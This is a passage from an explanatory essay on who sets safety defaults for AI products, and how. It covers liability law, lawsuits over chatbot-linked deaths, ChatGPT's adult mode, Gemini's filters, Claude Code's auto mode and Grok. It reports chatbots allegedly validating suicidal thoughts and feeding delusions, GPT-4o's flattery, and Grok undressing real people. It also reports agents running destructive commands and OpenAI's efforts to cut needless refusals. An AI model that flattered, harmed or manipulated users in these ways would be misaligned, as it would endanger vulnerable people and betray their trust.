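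A company therefore cannot defend a weak default merely by showing that its rivals' defaults are just as weak. A court can also treat a protection as part of reasonable care, and so as a legal duty, while most companies still lack it. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so Hand did not have to overrule a settled custom. He reasoned that those who thought the device necessary were right.

Hand also had good evidence that a radio would have made a difference. Four other tows had taken shelter, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done the same if he had received a forecast like the evening one. There was no comparable evidence for British broadband filters. Campaigners could demand that every provider copy Sky, but someone suing a provider for harm to a child would have struggled to prove that a filter would have prevented it. People can come to expect a default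 on weaker evidence than a court needs to find that its absence caused an injury.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under strict liability, the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective. American courts use two main tests for defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the second test, a design is defective if the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, favors the second test.

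New York judges weigh factors including the likelihood of injury, the cost of a safer design, and how far users could have known of the danger and avoided it. In California, where many of the chatbot cases were brought, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) lets plaintiffs rely on either consumer expectations or a comparison of risks and benefits. In 1994 the state's supreme court limited the use of consumer expectations to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience.

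As safety defaults harden into social expectations, they can change the result of the consumer-expectations test, which compares a product's safety with what an ordinary user expects. Once people are used to chatbots that offer a helpline number, a chatbot that doesn't may be less safe than they expect. But a company can benefit under the test from never having offered a protection, because its customers haven't learned to expect one. The test is also hard to apply to chatbots because nobody has good evidence of what parents expect from them.

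The alternative-design test avoids this circularity, and it fits defaults unusually well. When a protection is already in the settings menu, the safer design exists and the company has paid for it, so the dispute is over whether the protection should be on by default.

The earlier example of a passive user base, in which 3% of users have a protection under opt-in and 93% under opt-out, shows how much that can matter. Suppose the product would cause 100 serious injuries a year if nobody had the protection, the protection prevents half the injuries among users who have it, and all users face the same risk without it. Opt-in then prevents 100 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5 injuries a year, and opt-out prevents 100 × 0.93 × 0.5 = 46.5. Changing the default from opt-in to opt-out therefore prevents 45 more injuries a year with no new engineering.

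A court would still have to weigh those 45 injuries against the burden on people who don't want the protection. That burden may be trivial if they can turn the protection off in a second, but it is serious if the protection wrongly blocks a service they need, as some British filters did.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The new directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products. Member states have until that date to write the directive into national law. Courts may have to decide when an update changes an existing chatbot enough for it to count as a new product.

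The directive expressly covers software, including software used over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts ask what safety the public at large may rightly expect, rather than surveying users. They consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and any ability it has to keep learning. If a product is meant to prevent harm, they also consider any failure to do so.

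If the law requires a safety default, a product without it is defective. Common practice has a weaker effect. It may help show what people can rightly expect, but under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A rival's stronger settings for teenagers would not be enough to prove a chatbot defective.

The defense that the user could have changed the default is weaker under these rules than in New York. A company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of use, and according to the preamble to the rules, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. The company still owes full compensation if a third party's failure to act contributed to the injury, though the injured person's own fault can reduce the amount.

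A deployer that sells an AI system under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable if the model is a defective component, though it has a defence if the defect came from the deployer's design. In the homework example, the tutoring company would probably have to pay, and the developer would argue that its model was safe until the company instructed it to ignore everything but schoolwork.

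The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that an AI agent causes. An agent that spends a customer's savings without asking could be unsafe and still fall outside the directive. The customer would have to rely on contract, payment or consumer law.

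The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by somebody's fault, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build and sell an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that lawmakers were split over reviving the rules, with one Green member arguing that dangerous products, such as exploding phone chargers, are not considered innovative.

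### Where the chatbot lawsuits stand

Most rulings so far have decided whether a case may continue, not whether a chatbot caused harm. The most detailed is the Garcia order of May 2025. The court had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, so it made no findings about what Character.AI did to Sewell Setzer.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and therefore not subject to product liability. In its order, the court treated the app as a product for claims arising from its design, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The claims it attributed to design concerned the alleged failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The court also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants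 had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case, but the court was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the missing settings made the app defective.

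Lawyers disagree about how much the order matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a practice guide, treats it as extending to chatbots the reasoning courts had applied to social media design. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope. Courts are divided over product liability claims against social media companies. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles Superior Court judge rejected them but let negligence claims continue. Soon afterward, a federal judge in California allowed product claims about particular features.

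If courts keep separating design from expression, lawyers will have a reason to build their cases around defaults. Whether memory is on by default, whether a session has a time limit and whether the app checks ages are plainly design choices. A missing crisis referral is harder to classify, because it could be an absent safety feature or words the chatbot did not write.

The parents of Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose death led to Adam's Law, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT's design encouraged their son to depend on it, and that its memory feature was on by default and he had left it on. They later also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its written rules on suicide before he died. OpenAI denied liability that November. It blamed misuse of ChatGPT, noting that the terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent, and said the chatbot had directed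 him to seek help more than 100 times.

These are each side's claims, not findings. OpenAI's argument about its terms is a version of "the user could have changed it", and has the same weakness when the user is a teenager. Its point about the referrals is different because it concerns whether the safeguard operated. If a jury accepted that point, the question would become whether it is enough for a default to keep offering a helpline and then continue the conversation.

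Other suits followed quickly, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combines suits from several counties. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that the court found common questions of law and fact. That finding supports managing the cases together but does not mean that any of the allegations are true.

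In April a federal judge let a lawsuit continue over the deaths of a man and his mother, whom he killed before killing himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The judge was deciding whether the suit could proceed alongside a similar one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

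In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The complaints cite the age ratings OpenAI gave its app and guardrails that were allegedly easy to get around. In a deception case, a state compares what the company promised with what it delivered, and does not have to show that a chatbot is a product or that other companies do better. A developer can therefore create a legal standard for its own defaults by advertising them.

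### Whether adding a safeguard invites liability

Companies sometimes worry that a new protection will look like an admission that the old product was unsafe. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents plaintiffs from using a measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. They may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safeguard was feasible if the company denies that it was.

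California's rule is less protective. It bars using later improvements to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it does not apply to strict liability. The court doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, to keep evidence of one improvement from a jury. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raine family sued. A California jury's ability to treat them as evidence of an earlier defect could therefore depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

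These rules also apply only to injuries that came before the improvement. Someone harmed later can cite the improvement and argue that the company should have switched it on by default. Plaintiffs can usually cite it against other companies too, since federal courts have mostly limited Rule 407 to the defendant's own measures. Under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, a new safeguard increases the legal risk for rivals that lack it and for a company that builds it but leaves it off.

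The worry therefore has some basis, but it is a poor reason to leave a protection out, because the injuries would continue and each could lead to a lawsuit. It also doesn't match the behavior of OpenAI and Character.AI, which both added restrictions while families were suing them. But both companies were under intense public pressure at the time, and if lawyers had talked a company out of adding a protection, there would be no public record of it.

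A safeguard creates more legal risk for a company when people rely on it and it fails. Under a long-standing rule of American negligence law, someone who undertakes to protect another person may be liable for doing it carelessly if that person relied on the protection and was harmed as a result. ChatGPT's parental alerts could raise this problem. A parent who links an account during a crisis and then stops checking on the child, expecting ChatGPT to send an alert, may be worse off than one who never heard of the feature. OpenAI could easily have reduced that risk by stating in its help pages, from the start, that alerts do not work for about the first three hours.

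## How far a hardened default can be reversed

Removing a safeguard can be legally riskier than adding one, because some people will keep relying on it. The consequences depend on who reverses the default, and other people usually bear some of them.

| Reversal | Cost to whoever does it | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| A user changes a setting | Anything from one click to an identity check | Other people whom the choice affects |
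| A developer changes the default | Some engineering, complaints, possible lawsuits | Users who never notice that the protection has gone |
| One firm departs from common practice | Damage to its reputation, and trouble with regulators or payment companies, set against new customers | People outside the product, such as those whose pictures its users alter |
| A legislature repeals a duty | Time, votes and a fight with those who campaigned for it | People who relied on the law, and companies that paid to comply |

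A developer's change can affect many people without their knowledge. In the earlier example, 90% of users never touch a filter, and 30% of users want it. If the developer turns the filter off by default, 27% of all users lose a protection they want (0.9 × 0.3) and 63% lose a restriction they don't want. The developer cannot use usage data to distinguish these groups because neither has ever opened the menu.

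Legislatures do sometimes repeal a duty, and they can act quickly when it annoys people every day. Federal rules led American carmakers to fit nearly all 1974 models with an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it. In 2017 Congress cancelled rules, most of which had not yet taken effect, that would have required internet providers to get customers' permission before sharing their browsing history. In both cases the rules came before the practice they required was common, so few people had learned to expect the protection.

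### The argument that tightening is easier than loosening

Companies seem to add protections more readily than they remove them. The usual argument for why this should be so is:

1. People feel the loss of a protection more than they felt the gain (the endowment explanation of default effects).
2. If someone suffers harm after the removal, others can trace the harm to a decision.
3. The cost of keeping the protection falls thinly on many people and is hard to see.
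4. Tightening is therefore easier than loosening.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a protection takes ten minutes a year from each of 100 million users. At $12 an hour, that is $2 each, or $200 million in total. Suppose it also prevents ten serious injuries a year, each of which would do $10 million of harm, or $100 million in total. On these figures, the company should drop the protection. But hardly anyone complains about losing ten minutes, so the company may bear only 5% of the users' loss, or $10 million. If it drops the protection, lawyers and journalists may trace half of the new injuries to that decision, which would cost the company $50 million, so it keeps the protection.

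The same numbers do not explain why the company would have added the protection in the first place. Before it did, critics had no decision to point to, and the company might have been held responsible for only 5% of the injuries. That share would have cost it $5 million, less than the $10 million cost of complaints about the protection. The premises explain why companies keep protections they already have, but they don't show that new ones are easy to add. British broadband filters and Instagram's teenage accounts both took years of outside pressure.

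Only some people will feel the removal of a safety default as a loss. Many never look at their settings, and people can't miss a protection they didn't know they had. Those who found the restriction irritating will be glad to see it go. The sense of loss is probably strongest when one person values a protection that another puts up with, as with parents and teenagers.

Harm is easier to trace to a company's decision when the company publishes dated versions of its rules. Because OpenAI had published successive versions of its rules on suicide, Adam Raine's parents could allege that it weakened them before their son died. But critics can also blame a company for a protection it never added. Once one group has a protection, its absence for another group starts to look like a decision too. On the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, the technology writer Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer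 ChatGPT, just not for you*, called the launch an admission that the company could switch off harmful features for adults and chose not to.

British internet filters mistakenly blocked the websites of small charities, which rarely found out, so the premise that a default's harms stay hidden fits that case. It doesn't fit software that interrupts people all day, and that is the kind of software where companies have loosened defaults most.

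### ChatGPT's adult mode

For about three years, OpenAI largely banned sexual content from ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was proud that the company had resisted temptations such as adding a "sex bot avatar". Two months later, a day after California's governor vetoed the stricter of two bills on chatbots and children, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December.

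Altman said OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT heavily to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. The company would now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", as Ekpotu (2026) reports in *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*. OpenAI probably had a commercial motive as well. In O'Brien (2025), *Dating chatbot expert*, a researcher who studies companion chatbots predicted that erotic content would bring OpenAI "quick money".

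Adults would have had to verify their age and then switch the mode on, and nothing would have changed for anyone else. OpenAI was therefore planning to turn a fixed rule into a default that adults could change. According to Ekpotu, the mode would also have allowed franker talk about medicine and relationships, and darker fiction.

OpenAI missed the December date. Altman had declared a "code red" and moved staff to what he considered more important work on the model's intelligence, personality and proactivity. The delay also gave the company more time for age checks. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI still reported progress towards a version for adults, but in March it postponed the launch again, with no new date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson saying the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now".

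Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed it, and that one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees doubted that it suited OpenAI's mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds that investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths.

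OpenAI also had technical problems. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce such content reliably. Models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts, and engineers struggled to filter out those descriptions.

Age prediction was not accurate enough either. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10% of users, while The Decoder reports that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The two figures may measure different things. The Decoder also reports 100 million under-age users a week, so a 12% error rate would mean that the system treated 12 million minors as adults. How many of them could have reached explicit content depends on whether OpenAI would also have required proof of age, and the reports disagree about that.

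OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the project still had no launch date and the restrictions remained in place.

Adult mode fits the argument that loosening a default is hard, because the advisers and investors expected people to blame OpenAI for any harm that followed. But it doesn't prove the argument, because difficult training, a small market and more urgent work would have delayed any new feature, including a protective one, and the reports don't establish which reason was decisive. OpenAI also never lifted the ban, so no one lost a protection.

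### GPT-4o and the expectation of warmth

People also come to expect defaults unrelated to safety. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI let paying customers choose GPT-4o again.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% said that people depended on it for work. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 14.9% of the others, and in 16 of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they represent committed protesters rather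 than ChatGPT's users in general. Still, these people were making claims about what OpenAI owed them, and OpenAI had to explain itself, which is the sign of an expected practice.

By 2025, GPT-4o's warmth, which nobody had designed as a protection, looked more like a hazard. OpenAI had withdrawn an update that April because it made the model too flattering, and it listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) discusses both the users' protest over losing GPT-4o and the Raine family's claim that the model had validated their son's thoughts of self-harm. Replacing GPT-4o was therefore partly a tightening of safety defaults. But people resist losing what they are used to, whether or not it is safe, and users got OpenAI to undo some of the change within a day or so.

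OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then it had added settings for warmth and tone, and it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers and most people use ChatGPT for free. It also amounts to hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

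The second protest was larger than the first. Wu collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users as "revolting", partly over the newer model's colder personality. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o. Advance notice, the availability of substitutes, and the small share of customers it stood to lose probably made the protest easier to resist.

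### Filters that Google switched off

Developers have loosened some defaults with much less trouble. In February 2025 OpenAI removed some of the warnings ChatGPT displayed beside sensitive conversations. The next month it began letting its image generator depict public figures, who could opt out. In January 2026 it promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Users notice a needless refusal at once, but it would be hard to trace a particular injury to a missing warning.

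Google made a larger change in its Gemini API, which other companies use to build products on its models. In July 2024 the API's adjustable filters covered harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google told developers that the filters blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe by default.

In September 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) listed "Updated default filter settings" after a price cut and faster output. The new models' filters were off by default so that developers could choose what suited their product. Willison called this "a welcome change". For a time, Google kept the stricter default for its other models. The filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models, although protections against content that endangers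 children remain fixed.

Google now cites "the model's inherent safety" as the reason for its default in *Safety settings*. Better training may well have made the filters unnecessary, but the page includes no measurements. In 2024 Google advised developers to adjust the filters only if their product consistently required it, because the default suited most uses. It gives almost the same advice today, although the default has been reversed.

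Developers could see the problem with the old default because their products failed to answer, and they could take their business to another company. The risk of the new default falls on people who use those products and cannot tell whether the filters are on. In this case, the drawbacks of keeping the protection were easier to see than the risk of removing it, and it was removed.

### Agents that stop asking

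The burden of a safety default is most obvious when an agent asks permission before each action. Users of coding agents may face hundreds of permission prompts in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully.

People loosen this default for themselves as they gain experience. In figures that Anthropic published in February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. As *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes, automatic approval and interruption rise together, so some people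 may have stopped checking each step and begun watching the work as a whole.

But approval is weak evidence of what people want. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners may keep approving because they are tired or facing a deadline. A company that took their clicks as consent to a looser default would be mistaking high uptake for a preference.

Automatic approval has drawbacks. The study of mishandled files found that users had automatically approved the agent's actions in 80 of 290 reports. Those reports cannot show how much damage prompts would have prevented, because many users would have clicked "yes" anyway. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little detail to make an informed choice.

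In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Most of Anthropic's other Claude apps were due to follow from late October. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions already started with permission checks bypassed. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they were willing to refuse when the question seemed worth reading.

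To compare the two defaults, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one routine prompt for each tester with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

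The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since users choose their mode and the systems may flag each kind of session at a different rate. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. Even so, the gap in the experiment is too large to dismiss, and the old default protected people much less than they probably assumed.

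Users no longer approve each action, but the check that replaced their approval seems to work better. Anthropic also made the change easy to reverse. People who had set their own default kept it, large business customers got more time, and the agent goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Agents for everyday tasks have kept more of their approval prompts. In August 2026 ChatGPT Work, which can handle email and use websites on a person's behalf, still paused actions that needed approval until the user had reviewed them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Users may want these pauses. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of the 16 participants said they would use an automatic mode only when little was at stake. But most of the same people clicked "Always Allow" to stop the prompts, so their stated caution may not last.

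### Grok and the price of leaving common practice

Elon Musk's xAI made permissiveness a selling point for its chatbot Grok, and in 2025 offered paying subscribers an animated character that flirted with them. Users then posted large numbers of images on Musk's social network X in which Grok had undressed real people, some of them minors. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. TechSpot reports that the pressure forced xAI to make changes.

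The people in the pictures, who had never chosen any of Grok's settings, suffered most. In the organ donation game described earlier, players who saw someone leave the scheme tended to follow. By contrast, the first company to leave this common practice faced visible consequences, which seems to have made at least one rival more cautious. TechSpot cites the Grok scandal as a reason for investors' doubts about adult mode, as does Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

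Civitai, a site for AI-generated images, allowed sexual material from the start and let users decide what they saw. Those settings did not protect the people shown in the images. In 2025, under pressure from card companies and a new federal law on intimate images shared without consent, Civitai stopped users from creating deepfakes of real people. O'Brien reports that engagement then fell, so tightening the rules had a downside for Civitai too.

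### What makes a default easier to reverse

A company can reverse a default more easily if it gave a reason for it, because it can later argue that the reason no longer applies. Google could say that better models needed less filtering, and Microsoft could drop its Do Not Track default once websites were using that default as an excuse to ignore the signal. If nobody recorded why a protection exists, critics can supply the most alarming reason, and the company will have trouble showing that this reason no longer applies.

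Blame for changing a default is less one-sided when the company has measured the effects of the change. After an accident in auto mode, Anthropic can point to the accidents that manual approval would probably have allowed. OpenAI had no comparable evidence about erotic chats, and gave the lack of research as its reason for waiting. But companies choose which measurements to publish, so outsiders need enough data to check them.

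Separate settings for different groups let a company loosen a default for people who want that without removing protection for everyone else, but they work only as well as the company can tell the groups apart. Adult mode depended on distinguishing adults from minors, and an error rate that might be tolerable for blurring pictures was much harder to defend for explicit conversations. Separate settings can also create pressure to tighten a default, as Elgan's complaint on behalf of adults shows.

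A default is also harder to reverse once the law requires it. Google could turn off its filters in an update. But once California's new law takes effect in July 2027, companies will have to keep the two-hour daily limit on teenagers' use of companion chatbots unless a parent changes it, even if they find that it does no good. Only the legislature will be able to drop the requirement. A review date would at least force legislators to look at the evidence, but by then the evidence may be harder to get, because companies that obey the law will have no Californian teenagers without the default to compare with the rest.

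## Who should set defaults, and under what rules

Someone has to choose the default for every setting, even one that users can change. When a user asks a chatbot for a quick dinner idea, it has to suggest something, and its training has already made either prawns or lentils more likely.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler based their defence of defaults on this point, first in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003) and later in their book *Nudge* (2008). In outline, they argued that:

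1. In many situations, one option has to apply to people who do nothing.
2. Whichever option that is, more people will end up with it.
3. Whoever sets the default should therefore pick the option that leaves people better off, as those people would judge it themselves.
4. Anyone who disagrees can leave at little cost, so nobody loses any freedom.

To find out what people would judge to be better, Sunstein and Thaler suggested picking what most people would choose if they had to, making them choose, or picking the default that the fewest people switch away from. In the earlier example, 90% of users never touch the filter, 3% switch it on if it starts off, and 7% switch it off if it starts on, so the third method would leave it off by default. That method is sensible if everyone has about as much at stake, but it goes wrong if the 3% would come to serious harm without the filter and the 7%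 find the filter mildly annoying.

In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied that people can keep all their options and still lose autonomy, meaning control over their own deliberation. A default that works because people don't think about it bypasses their judgment, even if they could easily opt out.

The objection is weak when the designer can only replace one default with another, but stronger when the designer could have asked users instead. The fourth step of the argument also fails for some AI products. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager has to send a selfie to leave the teen settings, which is not a trivial burden.

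### Developers, users, parents, regulators or the public

Developers know the most about their products. They can see how a model fails across millions of conversations, test two defaults against each other and undo a mistake within a day. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can only send comments. A company that earns more when people stay longer or share more data has a conflict of interest when it chooses the settings that protect them. Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a small number of developers set AI models' values "with little opportunity for the public to weigh in".

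Users know best whether they want warm or brisk answers, and they mostly bear the consequences themselves. But most never open the settings menu, so leaving a setting to users often means leaving it to whoever chose the default. Users are also the wrong people to decide when someone else gets hurt, as happened to the people in pictures that Grok altered to undress them.

Parents know their own children better than any legislator does. In *Parents or States*, Calvert (2026) argues that because every child is unique, parents should make the first decision about screen time, not just have the power to undo the state's. But few families set up parental controls. Some children also need protection from their parents, and a crisis alert sent to a violent father could make things worse.

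Regulators can require what no company would do alone, and they can bind all competitors at once. But they know much less about the product than the companies do, and they are slow to correct a badly chosen limit. Virginia's legislature unanimously set a default limit of one hour a day on each social media app for everyone under 16. The limit was the same for a 15-year-old as for a six-year-old, and a child with five apps could still have spent five hours a day on them.

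The wider public has a claim too, because everyone lives with the expectations that popular products create. But the public does not have one view. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, object to "one-size-fits-all" alignment, the attempt to train AI on a single set of values. They think this approach assumes that reasonable people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough, which they doubt. An assistant trained on one society's manners will seem rude or obtuse in another. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity.

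One proposal is to let communities adapt AI to their own norms and to spread authority over it among many bodies. Its proponents warn that people may behave as if they agree with a rule because of pressure or habit. A default that nearly everyone keeps can therefore hide lasting disagreement. Adapting AI to each community is also difficult because somebody has to speak for that community, and a default that suits its elders may not suit its teenagers or its dissenters.

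Users, regulators and developers should each set some defaults. Users have the best claim to decide matters of taste. Regulators have the best claim where a company profits from the worse default, or where the harm falls on people who cannot choose for themselves. Developers will have to set most of the remaining defaults, since there are too many for anyone else to consider, but they can be required to explain their choices and consult others.

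### Two attempts to ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had no familiarity with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements through an online tool called Polis, and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderators removed duplicates and nonsense.

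Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, so a statement needed support from both groups, not just overall popularity. A statement that 90% of one group and 85% of the other supported would score 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.77, above the cut-off of about 0.72. With 95% and 60%, it would score 0.57 and fail, even if the first group was much larger.

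About half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in the constitution Anthropic was using. The public emphasized objectivity more, as well as making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other at mathematics and language.

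In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but the public did not gain control of Claude. The scoring method also limits what such an exercise can settle. It protects minorities from rules they dislike by discarding whatever the groups disagree about, and developers most need guidance on those questions.

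For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples instead of principles. A third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person read five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. This agreement does not show that the public approved of the Spec, because participants did not review the document itself, OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that applied the Spec had earlier learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

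OpenAI adopted some of the changes the survey suggested. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one, a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the politician or party. Many participants also wanted political messages tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation. It deferred a popular request for erotica for adults, noting that participants had not weighed it against children's safety. Proposals to change higher-authority rules were less likely to succeed, and OpenAI did not ask participants to approve the final wording.

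People's reasons varied more than the 80% suggests. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants had written for judging answers. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some wanted no moral commentary and others wanted the model to point out the harm to women. The researchers then used these criteria to score new answers. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons, but matched an individual's preference in only slightly over 60%; guessing would match 50%. A default that fits the average preference will therefore disappoint many participants.

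Both consultations were mainly about how a model should answer, not about settings such as memory, time limits or parental alerts. Organizers could easily add these settings and show participants the likely errors on each side before they vote.

### The available instruments

A mandated default makes sense when most people would want the same thing and companies have a reason to offer the opposite. It works only if the regulator knows what most people want and companies can't talk people out of the default, as American banks did with overdrafts.

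Active choice suits settings on which people have their own, differing views. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues reported in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009) that when a company required new employees to say yes or no to a pension, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when they had to opt in. The questions have to be short, neutral and within the person's ability to answer. They also have to be few, because someone who faces 30 of them while setting up a phone will click anything to finish.

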